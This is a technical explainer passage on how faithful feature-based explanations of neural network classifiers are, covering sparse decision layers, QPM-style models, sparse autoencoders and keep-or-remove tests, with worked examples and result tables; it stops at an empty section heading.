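# Measuring the faithfulness of explanations built on selected deep features

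## What an explanation by deep features claims

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. It does this through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the numbers it receives. There are far too many numbers for anyone to follow the whole calculation, so researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to make such systems understandable, look for shorter accounts of why a network gave a particular answer. One kind of account attributes the answer to a handful of values inside the network, but it is difficult to establish whether those values really produced it.

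### Features and the decision layer

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, treat a deep network as a "deep feature extractor" followed by a linear "decision layer". The extractor is every layer except the last. Its output is a list of numbers, the deep features, some of which respond to recognisable things such as a feathery texture, while others respond to nothing a person could easily name. The decision layer then computes one score for each class:

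logit of a class = (w₁ × h₁) + (w₂ × h₂) + … + (wₙ × hₙ) + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the feature values for this input, w₁ to wₙ are the class's weights for those features, and b is the bias, which is the same for every input. The logit is the class's raw score, and the model predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The product of a weight and a feature value is that feature's contribution, the amount it adds to the logit.

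Suppose a network uses six deep features to tell foxes from wolves. Real features don't come with names, so the names below are only for convenience. Here is the arithmetic for one photograph.

| Feature | Value | Weight, fox | Weight, wolf | Contribution, fox | Contribution, wolf | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddish coat | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 | +3.0 |
| Narrow muzzle | 2.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 | +2.0 |
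| Large ears | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| White tail tip | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.2 | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| Fur texture | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Long legs | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Bias | | | | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| **Logit** | | | | **8.6** | **1.0** | **+7.6** |

Fox wins by 7.6. Fur texture contributes more to the fox logit than any other feature, but it adds the same amount to the wolf logit, so it doesn't affect the margin. The margin comes from the coat, the muzzle, the ears and the tail tip. Weights alone would also mislead here, although *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes linear models as ones in which the size and sign of a weight directly indicate contribution. The ears have the largest fox weight in the table but contribute less than the coat, because the coat feature has twice the value in this photograph.

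### Why people shorten the list

Real decision layers are much larger. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 deep features, and its decision layer for the 1,000 ImageNet image classes has more than two million weights. Such a layer is dense, meaning that every class uses nearly all the features. Anyone with access to the network can compute each contribution exactly, but the result for a single class is 2,048 positive and negative numbers, many of them small and most of them belonging to features without names. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, call this "a decision no human can follow". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already argued that linearity alone does not make a model transparent, and that a linear model with enough dimensions may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

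People therefore shorten the list of features. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites the psychological finding that humans can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017) notes that people like explanations of the form "A is something because of B, C, and D". The law sometimes requires a short list, as when American creditors must state the "principal reasons" for turning down an applicant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for producing these reasons. It groups related inputs into factors, divides the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among those factors, and reports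 the factors with the largest shares.

There are two ways to get a short list of features from a deep network. One is to keep the dense decision layer and report only its most prominent features, which Wong and colleagues call feature highlighting. The other is to fit a sparse decision layer, in which each class uses only a few features (about 20 for an ImageNet class in their work), and report all of them. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) describes the trade-offs for classifiers that base their decisions on training examples, and the same reasoning applies to features. If the model uses all its features and the explanation shows them all, no accuracy or faithfulness is lost, but the list overwhelms the reader. Showing only some of the features the model used makes the explanation easier to read but somewhat less faithful. If the model uses only a few features, the explanation can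 show all of them, and any loss is in accuracy instead.

### Faithfulness and what people mistake for it

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produces the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe it as accurately representing "the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", while Shanklin and colleagues refer to the model's behaviour on a particular input. The second definition is easier to test because behaviour is observable. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions, and validating faithfulness remains an open problem. The problem is somewhat smaller at the decision layer, where the weights and feature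 values can be read directly. It is still uncertain what a shortened list of features leaves out, what the features represent, and how the earlier layers computed them.

An explanation can be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong. If the animal in the photograph is a wolf with an unusually red coat, the answer "fox" is wrong, but "because of the reddish coat" may still be a faithful explanation of it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that a test of faithfulness should not use human-provided correct answers, because a model's mistakes should be explainable just as well as its successes.

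Plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to a reader, causes more trouble. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) give the example of an image network that recognises a rabbit. An earlier method ranked the rabbit's head as the top reason, while their own method, which scored higher on their tests of faithfulness, ranked the body fur first. People find the head a more natural reason, but that is not evidence that the network relied on it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *ERASER*, a benchmark of texts in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Agreement with these markings measures plausibility but does not establish that the model relied on the marked words. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive but false explanation of it, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

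Readability, which is more basic than plausibility, is whether a person can understand the named feature at all. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, score it separately from faithfulness, by the coherence of the patterns that most strongly activate a feature. In the fox example, "fur texture" is readable but has no bearing on the choice between fox and wolf, while an obscure feature could determine the whole decision.

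Any shortened account loses information, so Jacovi and Goldberg regard strict, all-or-nothing faithfulness as a "unicorn" and argue for judging faithfulness by degree. That seems especially right for short lists of features, where the omission is deliberate and the sensible question is how much it matters.

### Sufficiency, necessity and simulatability

A bare list of features is ambiguous because, as Shanklin and colleagues note, it can mean that the prediction depends on these features or that they are enough to support it. Necessity is how much of the model's behaviour is lost when one removes the named features, and sufficiency is how much remains when one keeps only those features.

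Both tests require ablation, which means replacing a feature's value with a neutral one and rerunning the rest of the calculation. The neutral value may be zero or the feature's average over many inputs. In *Beyond Sufficiency*, which deals with time series, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) draw a random replacement from a distribution with the mean and variance of the training data. Some methods treat a direction across many units as the feature, such as a direction from a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder. Li and colleagues then look for the smallest change to the layer that brings the feature's activation to zero. For a single unit, this means setting the unit to zero.

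DeYoung and colleagues turned the two ideas into scores for words in a text, and the same subtraction works for deep features:

- sufficiency score = probability with everything present − probability with only the named features (low is good)
- comprehensiveness score = probability with everything present − probability without the named features (high is good)

If the explanation is "fox, because of the reddish coat and narrow muzzle" and the neutral value is zero, keeping only those two features and the biases gives logits of 3.7 for fox and −1.1 for wolf. The model still predicts fox, and the probability falls only from 99.95% to 99.2%, a sufficiency score of about 0.008. Removing the two features and restoring the others gives logits of 5.0 and 2.4. The model again predicts fox, at 93.1%, so the comprehensiveness score is only about 0.07. The pair is sufficient but not necessary for the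 decision, because the ears and the tail tip also support fox. The prediction changes only when all four fox features are removed. Any one of them is enough alone, so four explanations that each name a different feature would all pass the sufficiency test.

The unit of measurement matters too. Removing the coat and muzzle lowered the probability by only seven points, but it cut the margin between the logits from 7.6 to 2.6. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a set of features as sufficient, to within a tolerance, if the output with only that set stays close to the original output. A set is necessary if the output without it falls close to a baseline, the output when every feature takes a neutral value. According to the paper, a sufficient set may not be necessary when the remaining features are also important. For the fox margin, however, the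 two gaps are equal. Keeping only the pair gives a margin of 4.8, which is 2.8 below the original 7.6, and removing the pair gives 2.6, which is 2.8 above the baseline of −0.2. In a linear layer with fixed neutral values, both gaps equal what the unnamed features add to the margin. The two tests give different results when one measures decisions or probabilities, or when there is a nonlinear calculation between the features and the output.

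Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that detects heart attacks from electrocardiograms. A raised segment in some leads of the trace is the decisive sign, and a lowered segment in the opposing leads usually accompanies it. Keeping either one alone can preserve the prediction. But if the model relies mainly on the raised segment, masking that segment flips the prediction, while masking the lowered one changes nothing.

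Interactions between features also complicate explanations. Shanklin and colleagues construct a loan applicant for whom a short credit history and high credit use raise the score for default by 4, but only when they occur together, while two other factors independently raise it by 3 and 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the other two factors. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would have lowered the score by the full 4. A linear decision layer cannot produce this conflict because its features' contributions simply add up, but the layers before it can.

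Simulatability is how well a person who has seen the explanation can predict what the model will do. Wong and colleagues stress that the person must reproduce the model's decision even when it is wrong. Lipton set a stricter standard, under which a person should be able to work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This definition is testable, but a person may predict well for reasons unrelated to whether the explanation is true, such as already knowing what foxes look like, so it is safer to keep simulatability and faithfulness separate.

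### Which model the explanation describes

An explanation may describe the original, unmodified network. The table above describes it fully, while a list of the table's top features describes only part of it. Both use the network's actual weights, so the only issue at the decision layer is how much the list omits.

An explanation may instead describe a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the network's output. Qi and colleagues leave the network unchanged and attach a small module that compresses one of its layers into a few new features and tries to reproduce the logit from them. Faithfulness here usually means how closely the surrogate imitates the network. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) measures it, for explanations that can simulate a model's output, as the total error between the two sets of predictions. But Qi and colleagues point out that the network's output, used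 as its own explanation, would be perfectly faithful and tell the reader nothing. A surrogate can also match a model's outputs without using the same information. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history, and a surrogate can use that same correlation to imitate the scores.

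An explanation may instead describe a new model. Wong and colleagues keep a network's deep features but replace its old decision weights with a sparse decision layer, fitted using the elastic net, a method that pushes most weights to zero. The result is a different classifier, which can give different answers from the original. Its short list of features may fully account for its own final step and still be a poor account of the original network. Su and colleagues, who also fit new classifiers on a trained network's features, state that their explanations are faithful to the new classifiers and not to the original network. If someone replaced the fox network's decision layer with one that used only the coat and the ears, "coat and ears" would list every feature the replacement used, but it would leave out the muzzle and tail tip, which the original also used. Anyone who calls an explanation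 faithful therefore needs to specify whether they mean faithful to the original network, to the surrogate, or to the model with the new decision layer.

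## How the features are selected

The selection method also determines which model the explanation describes. Some methods select features from the network without changing it. Others fit new decision weights, retrain the features, or rewrite a layer using a newly learned dictionary.

### Reading off the largest weights

The simplest method takes a trained dense layer, sorts one class's weights by size and reports the first five or ten features, without changing the network. The ranking depends on each feature's scale, because a feature that ranges from 0 to 100 needs only a small weight to have a large effect. Wong and colleagues avoid this problem in their own fits by first rescaling every feature to mean zero and variance one.

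One can also rank features by their contribution, which requires a particular input, or by the difference between their contributions to two classes. In the fox example, the ears rank first by weight, the fur texture by contribution and the coat by difference, so a list of "top features" means little unless its author states the ranking method.

The cut-off is harder to defend. Ordinary training does not push a layer to concentrate the evidence for a class in a few features, and the 2,000 or so weights below the cut-off can together matter more than those above it. Wong and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy dropped sharply when a dense layer could use only its ten largest weights per class.

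### Fitting a sparse decision layer

Wong and colleagues therefore use the elastic net to fit a sparse layer instead. It takes the deep features of the training examples together with the correct labels, and it returns new weights and biases. In the simplest case, where the model predicts a single number, the elastic net finds the weights β and the bias β₀ that minimise

(1/2N) × Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − xᵢ·β)² + λ × [ ½(1 − α) × Σⱼ βⱼ² + α × Σⱼ |βⱼ| ]

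The first part is the squared prediction error over N examples, where xᵢ holds the features of example i and yᵢ is its target. For classification, a loss based on the probability of the correct class replaces the squared error. The second part is the elastic net penalty. λ sets its overall strength, and α, a number between 0 and 1, divides that strength between the absolute sizes of the weights (the L1 part) and their squares (the L2 part). Setting α to 1 gives the lasso, and setting it to 0 gives ridge regression.

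Only the L1 part of the penalty sets weights to exactly zero. The squared (L2) penalty is nearly flat close to zero, so ridge regression leaves tiny weights in place. The L1 penalty rises at a constant rate from zero, so a weight stays at zero unless moving it improves the predictions faster than the penalty rises. After each update, the solver moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any weight that would cross zero to 0. If the amount is 0.1, a weight of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and a weight of 0.06 becomes 0. The solver then shrinks the remaining weights slightly to account for the L2 part.

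Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so Wong and colleagues compute a regularisation path, a series of 100 layers from sparse to dense. The path begins at the smallest λ for which every weight is zero and only the biases remain, and it ends at a thousandth of that value. Each solution is the starting point for computing the next.

The standard software for such paths, glmnet, adjusts one weight at a time, which makes it hard to speed up with a graphics card's parallel processors. GLM-SAGA, a solver by Wong and colleagues, updates all the weights together from small batches of examples. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the right update, and the underlying algorithm, SAGA, reduces the noise by storing each example's most recent contribution. For ImageNet, storing the contributions in full would take about two million numbers for each of more than a million images. But in a linear model,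 an example's contribution is its error on each class multiplied by its feature values, so the solver can store just the errors, which takes 1,000 numbers per image.

On 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a data set with ten classes, glmnet took nearly 13 hours on a six-core processor and GLM-SAGA took 33 minutes on a graphics card. With only 1,000 images, glmnet was faster, taking 2 minutes while GLM-SAGA took 9. GLM-SAGA computed the full ImageNet path in about six hours. Because of how GLM-SAGA saves memory, the published convergence proof no longer strictly applies, but Wong and colleagues report that it converges well in practice.

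To choose one layer from the path, they hold back 10% of the training data and take the sparsest layer whose accuracy on that data is within 5% of the best, a threshold they describe as illustrative. For ImageNet, the chosen layer uses about 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048, and the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 falls only from 74.0% to 72.2%. The change in accuracy varies between tasks. On Places-10, which has ten kinds of scene, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.4%, while on a task of detecting insulting comments it rose from 72.7% to 77.1%. The rise may be because a layer with fewer weights is less able to overfit the training data.

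The path also gives another way to rank the original network's features. As λ falls, features acquire non-zero weights one after another, and Wong and colleagues suggest that this order may indicate how useful each feature is to the standard network. But the order comes from newly fitted layers trained on the correct labels, so it reflects which features help to predict those labels. The original decision layer may weight the features quite differently.

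### Selecting units from every layer

Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, apply the lasso to units throughout the network. For every training image, they record how strongly each filter in each layer responds, rescale the responses so that layers with many filters don't dominate, and join them into one long list. They leave out the layers nearest the output, which are too directly tied to the answer. The lasso then predicts the labels from this list:

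minimise ‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖² subject to Σ|w| ≤ μ for each class

X holds the responses, L the labels and W the weights. μ limits each class's total absolute weight, and lowering it has the same effect as raising λ. With μ set to 10, the method selected between 46 and 248 units, depending on the data set.

The selection leaves the network unchanged. The fitted weights are used only to pick out units and, for a new image, to rank them by weight times response. Unlike the weights of a sparse decision layer, they play no part in the network's own calculation, so a selected unit that responds to snow might predict "fox" well even if the later layers make no use of it. The selection therefore needs a separate check. Oramas and colleagues used ablation and found that setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy more than setting randomly chosen units to zero.

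### Selecting and then retraining

Twenty features per class is still more than most people can keep in mind, and the features differ from class to class. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) limited GLM-SAGA to five features per class, but the ImageNet layer as a whole still used 1,627 features, and accuracy fell to 58.0%. Norrenbrock's group in Hannover has developed a series of models that first choose a small set of features and then retrain the network to use them.

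The SLDD-Model ("sparse low-dimensional decision"), which Norrenbrock and colleagues introduced in *Take 5*, uses 50 features in all and an average of at most five per class. Training begins with an ordinary dense network and an extra term, the feature diversity loss. Each deep feature is the average of a feature map, a grid that shows where in the image the feature responds. The diversity loss finds the largest value across all the maps at each grid position and adds up these values. For two maps that each sum to 1, the total is about 1 if they peak at the same spot and about 2 if they peak at different spots. Training increases this total, so the features spread out over different parts of the image. The full version of the loss also gives more weight to features that are active and important for the predicted class.

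An adapted form of GLM-SAGA then selects features one at a time, always adding the one with the largest weights across all classes, until there are 50. Ordinary GLM-SAGA fits a sparse layer on those 50. Finally, Norrenbrock and colleagues freeze that layer and retrain the rest of the network, so that the features adapt to the few connections they have. On ImageNet, this last step raised accuracy from 44.8% to 72.8%, compared with 76.1% for the dense network. When they kept five features per class but let the model use all 2,048, retraining raised accuracy from 62.2% to 76.7%, slightly above the dense network. That comparison slightly favors the sparse model, because the dense baseline was a ready-made network without the extra training.

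*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) also simplifies the weights. It takes the densest layer on the regularisation path, keeps only the largest weights (an average of five per class), and sets each to their average size, preserving its sign. A feature then counts for a class, against it, or not at all. The method retrains the features, fits the layer again, and repeats the cycle several times. Repeating the cycle should remove connections that rest on accidental patterns, because a feature shared by many classes has to respond to something they really have in common.

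They tested this on TravelingBirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is correlated with the species during training but not during testing. The dense network scored 39.4%, the SLDD-Model 64.1% and Q-SENN 67.3%. A five-feature layer without retraining scored only 36.0%. Limiting the number of features therefore did not by itself reduce the network's reliance on backgrounds, and the improvement came from how the group trained and retrained the features.

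QPM, the quadratic programming enhanced model, treats selection as a single optimisation problem. Let s(d) be 1 if the model keeps feature d and 0 otherwise, and let w(c,d) be 1 if class c uses feature d. The program chooses both sets of values to maximise

Σ a(c,d) × w(c,d) × s(d) − Σ r(d,d′) × s(d) × s(d′) + Σ b(d) × s(d)

where each sum runs over all the classes and features that appear in it. The number a(c,d) is the correlation between a feature's value and membership of the class, so the first term favours features that go with the classes they serve. The second term subtracts r(d,d′), the similarity between two features, whenever the model keeps both. The third favours features that respond to a small part of the image. The constraints are that the model keeps exactly 50 features, every class uses exactly five, and no two classes use the same five.

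Solving the problem exactly is infeasible at this size, so Norrenbrock and colleagues relax some constraints and restore them where the solution violates them. This method comes within 1% of the best possible value and takes about 11 hours for ImageNet. They then retrain the features as before. A QPM has no biases and its weights are all 0 or 1, so a class's logit is the sum of its five feature values. This makes classes easy to compare. One QPM separates Rottweilers from Dobermans only by a feature for the head, and it misclassified a Doberman as a Rottweiler in a photograph where the head was out of view.

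*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) adds a requirement that many pairs of similar classes share all but one of their features. It also sets negative feature values to zero and adds a training term that encourages all of a class's features to respond to images of that class.

In *DINO-QPM* (April 2026), Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn start with a different kind of network, DINOv2, which they leave unchanged. DINOv2 is a large general-purpose image network trained without labels, and it produces a list of numbers for each small patch of an image. A small added network turns these numbers into new features, averages each feature over the patches, and passes the averages to a QPM decision layer. Only the added parts need training, which takes 6 seconds per pass through the data on their hardware, compared with 40 for a ResNet-50 QPM.

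The table gives accuracy in per cent on CUB-2011 (200 bird species), Stanford Cars (196 car models) and ImageNet. The ResNet-50 figures come from the QPM and CHiQPM papers, whose set-up gives slightly different numbers for the SLDD-Model than *Take 5* does. The DINOv2 figures use photographs not cropped to the bird, so they are comparable only with one another.

| Model | What is new | Features in all | Per class | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
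|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-50 | – | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| GLM-SAGA, five per class | Weights | 807 to 1,627 | 5 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 58.0 |
| SLDD-Model | Weights and features | 50 | 5 | 84.5 | 91.1 | 72.7 |
| Q-SENN | Weights and features | 50 | 5 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 |
| QPM | Weights and features | 50 | 5 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |
| CHiQPM | Weights and features | 50 | 5 | 85.3 | 91.9 | 75.3 |
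| DINOv2, dense layer on its whole-image summary | Weights | 768 | 768 | 87.9 | 91.7 | – |
| DINOv2, dense version of DINO-QPM | Weights and features | 512 | 512 | 78.1 | 92.9 | – |
| DINO-QPM | Weights and features | 50 | 5 | 88.3 | 94.0 | – |

With fixed features, cutting to five per class lowers ImageNet accuracy by 18 points, compared with about two points for the 20 to 30 features that Wong and colleagues chose. Retraining the features reduces the loss at five per class to between one and three and a half points. DINO-QPM even outperforms its own dense version by ten points on birds, but the sparse decision layer may not account for the whole gain. Zimmermann and colleagues also penalise features that respond over large areas of the image, and accuracy rose considerably as they strengthened that penalty.

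Retraining changes the features, which the table doesn't show. With the decision layer frozen, the 28-point improvement on ImageNet can only come from such changes. The explanation "these five features" is exact for the final step of the retrained model, but those features are no longer the ones the original network computed. The accuracy figures also compare each model with the correct labels, so they don't measure how often the retrained model and the original give the same answer.

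### Selecting from a learned dictionary

All of the methods above select individual units of the network. But one unit may respond to several unrelated things, and *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports such mixed features even in QPMs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to provide better candidates. It learns a dictionary of directions across many units and represents each activation as a combination of a few of them.

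The idea is older than neural network interpretability. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts, researchers in signal processing had long looked for ways to write a signal as the sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Their methods usually ran a separate search for every signal, which is too slow for modern language models. An SAE instead trains an encoder to produce the combination in one step. If h is the list of activations in a layer, the usual form, which appears in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is:

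- encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc × (h − b_dec) + b_enc)
- decoder: ĥ = W_dec × z + b_dec
- loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ|zⱼ|

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one SAE latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction in the layer. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its activation and adds the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. The first part of the loss penalises a poor approximation, and the second is the lasso's L1 penalty, applied to activations instead of weights. As a result, the selection changes with every input, whereas a sparse decision layer has one fixed list per class. The dictionary is also much longer than the list of units it replaces. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE turns 768 activations from an image network into 8,192 latents.

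An SAE could lower the L1 penalty without changing its reconstructions by halving every latent's activation and doubling the length of its direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that implementations often fix the length of the directions, which prevents this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a remaining problem. The penalty falls when activations get smaller, even if the same latents stay active, so training makes the activations too low and the approximation somewhat worse. TopK SAEs avoid this by keeping a set number of the largest latents for each input. BatchTopK SAEs fix only the average number per input, because some inputs contain more to describe than others.

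Whatever the design, ĥ rarely equals h exactly, and the difference is the reconstruction error. The aircraft SAE accounts for 99.78% of the variance in the activations. However, *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error measures distance between activations and does not directly show whether a given target can still be predicted from the reconstruction. Suppose a layer has two units with activations 3.1 and 3.9, and an SAE reconstructs them as 3.0 and 4.0. The squared error is less than 0.1% of the squared size of the original. But if a class has weights of 4 and −4 for these units, their joint contribution to its logit changes by 25%, from −3.2 to −4.0. A full account of the original network's decision would have to include the error as an extra, unnamed item.

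Researchers therefore also measure the effect of the error on the model. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which studies a network trained on the board game Othello, uses a score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (loss with the reconstruction − loss with the layer set to zero) / (loss of the unmodified model − loss with the layer set to zero)

The loss is the model's error in predicting the next move. A loss recovered score of 1 means that the reconstruction does not increase the loss, and 0 means that it is as bad as deleting the layer's output. Because deletion can increase the loss greatly, the reconstruction may still increase it noticeably when the score is high. For example, if the loss is 2.0 for the unmodified model, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10 with the layer's output deleted, the score is 0.95, although the reconstruction has increased the loss by a fifth.

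### Correlated features and non-unique selections

A selection can look like the only good one when another would have done equally well. Suppose two coat features in the fox network always took the same value, and the best prediction needed their weights to total 2. Weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 would all give the same logits and the same L1 penalty, since the absolute values add up to 2 each time. The lasso therefore has no unique solution, and the software may report either feature alone.

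The L2 part of the elastic net breaks the tie in favour of an equal split, because half the sum of the squares is 2 when one feature has all the weight and only 1 when the two features share it equally. Wong and colleagues chose the elastic net partly because it has a unique solution and highly correlated features tend to enter the regularisation path together.

Even when the solution is unique, a small change in the training data can change which features are selected. Suppose the two features have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and correlations of 0.80 and 0.79 with the target. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.99, the value that Wong and colleagues used in their timing tests, the squared-error version of the elastic net gives the first feature a weight of 0.70 and the second a weight of zero. If a new sample of training data swapped the 0.80 and the 0.79, the two weights would swap as well.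 With α = 0.5, the L2 penalty is strong enough to keep both features, with weights of 0.45 and 0.28, but the list of selected features is then longer.

If a sparse layer uses only the first of two coat features, an explanation of that layer correctly leaves out the second, but the original dense network may have used both.

QPM reduces redundancy directly, through the term that penalises similar features. On the bird data, adding this term to the basic objective reduced the average similarity between each feature and its nearest match from 33.9% to 22.7%, and accuracy rose from 84.6% to 85.0%. The penalty stops the model from keeping two near-copies, but a tiny difference can still decide which one it keeps. The penalty can also favour a feature merely because it differs from the others. *Towards interpretable AI with quantum annealing feature selection* (2026), which uses a similar term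 to choose feature maps from an unmodified network, warns that the term can bring in maps of the background because they differ from the maps of the main object.

*Finding Alternate Features in Lasso* (Hara and Maehara, 2016) proposes reporting the selected features together with others that could replace them. The method sets one selected feature's weight to zero, holds the other selected weights fixed, and checks which unselected features would then receive a non-zero weight. It ranks these substitutes by how little they worsen the lasso objective, so a near-copy of the original feature comes first.

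They tried the method on newsgroup posts about medicine and space, where the lasso had selected 31 words out of 21,369. For "space" the closest substitute was "shuttle", as expected. For "gordon" the substitutes included "banks", "skepticism" and "shameful", all from the signature of one frequent contributor to the medical group. These substitutes made it obvious that the model was recognising a signature, which could not be seen from the original list. The method exchanges only one feature at a time, so it can miss cases where two features together could replace a third.

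With sparse autoencoders, the candidate features also depend on how one trains the dictionary. *From States to Dynamics* compares eight autoencoder designs on the same layer of the Othello network, each with 8,192 latents. With default settings, the average number of active latents ranged from about 32 to 1,808. Even when the number of active latents was matched, scores for how well the latents captured the state of the board ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

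## Keeping or removing the top features at the decision layer

The decision layer is the easiest place to test a short list of features, because each feature's effect on a logit is its weight times its value. Wong and colleagues ran two tests on both their sparse layers and the original dense layers. For each class, they ranked the features by absolute weight. In the first test, they set all but the k largest weights to zero and measured accuracy on test data. In the second, they set the k largest weights to zero and kept the rest. They used k = 10 for images and k = 5 for text, and did not refit the remaining weights. High accuracy in the first test indicates that the top features are sufficient, and a sharp drop in the second indicates that they are necessary.

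### Why a dense layer can fail

A dense layer can fail this test even if each of its top features contributes far more than any of the rest. Suppose that, for one photograph, the ten top features of a class contribute 0.5 each to its logit and the other 2,038 contribute 0.01 each. The top ten add up to 5 and the others to 20.38, so the top ten supply only about a fifth of the logit, although each contributes 50 times as much as any of the others.

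Losing four fifths of a logit may not change the decision, because the other classes lose part of their logits too. But if a rival class gets 0.6 from each of its top ten features and 0.005 from each of the others, the decision depends on which features are kept. With all the features, the first class wins by 25.38 to 16.19. With only the top ten for each class, it loses by 5 to 6. Without them, it wins by 20.38 to 10.19. The top ten are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the original decision, and someone who saw only their contributions would expect the model to choose the rival class.

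### Results for dense and sparse layers

The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Wong and colleagues measured. "Top" means the decision layer kept only the top features, and "rest" means it kept only the others. Wong and colleagues trained the networks marked "robust" on images altered to mislead them, and the network marked "wide" has wider layers. SST is a collection of sentences from film reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative. The last three tasks are to detect toxic, obscene and insulting comments, and half the comments in each test set are of the kind to be detected.

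| Task | k | Chance | Dense: all | Sparse: all | Dense: top | Sparse: top | Dense: rest | Sparse: rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 0.1 | 74.03 | 72.24 | 58.46 | 69.78 | 55.22 | 10.84 |
| ImageNet, wide | 10 | 0.1 | 77.07 | 73.48 | 72.42 | 73.45 | 48.75 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet, robust | 10 | 0.1 | 61.23 | 59.99 | 28.99 | 45.82 | 34.65 | 19.83 |
| Places-10 | 10 | 10 | 83.30 | 77.40 | 83.60 | 77.40 | 81.20 | 10.00 |
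| Places-10, robust | 10 | 10 | 80.20 | 77.80 | 76.10 | 76.60 | 76.40 | 40.20 |
| SST | 5 | about 50 | 91.51 | 90.37 | 53.10 | 90.37 | 91.28 | 50.92 |
| Toxic comments | 5 | 50 | 83.33 | 82.47 | 55.35 | 82.33 | 57.87 | 50.00 |
| Obscene comments | 5 | 50 | 80.41 | 77.32 | 50.03 | 72.39 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Insulting comments | 5 | 50 | 72.72 | 77.14 | 50.00 | 75.80 | 50.00 | 50.00 |

On ImageNet, keeping only the top ten features of the standard dense layer gives 58.46% accuracy. That is high for half a per cent of the weights, but the layer does almost as well when those features are removed instead. In the sparse layer, the top ten features account for nearly all the accuracy, and removing them reduces it to 10.84%.

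The dense layer for film reviews fails this test most clearly. Keeping only its top five features gives accuracy barely above chance, and removing them lowers accuracy by less than a quarter of a percentage point. An explanation that listed those five would therefore name features that are insufficient on their own and hardly needed for the classification.

On Places-10, the top ten features of the dense layer score slightly higher than the whole layer, although Wong and colleagues write that the top features of dense layers consistently fall short of the model's full performance. These ten features score 83.60%, compared with 77.40% for the entire sparse layer. On the wide ImageNet network, the top ten come within five points of the full dense layer.

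Some sparse layers fail too. An extended version of the table covers twelve classifiers, one for each of six kinds of offensive comment in each of two networks. With only their top five features, three of the twelve sparse layers fall to exactly 50%. One of these, for identity-based hate, scores 71.98% with all its features. The dense layers do worse, with none of the twelve above 58%.

A classifier can get exactly 50% accuracy on a balanced test set by giving every comment the same label. Suppose toxic comments score +1, harmless ones score −1, and the threshold is zero. Removing a group of features that adds 3 to every comment's score changes the scores to −2 and −4. The classifier then labels every comment harmless, although the remaining features still separate the two kinds perfectly and a new threshold of −3 would restore full accuracy. The 50% results therefore show that the reduced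 layer no longer works without adjustment, but not that the remaining features carry no information about the answer.

### Redundant features

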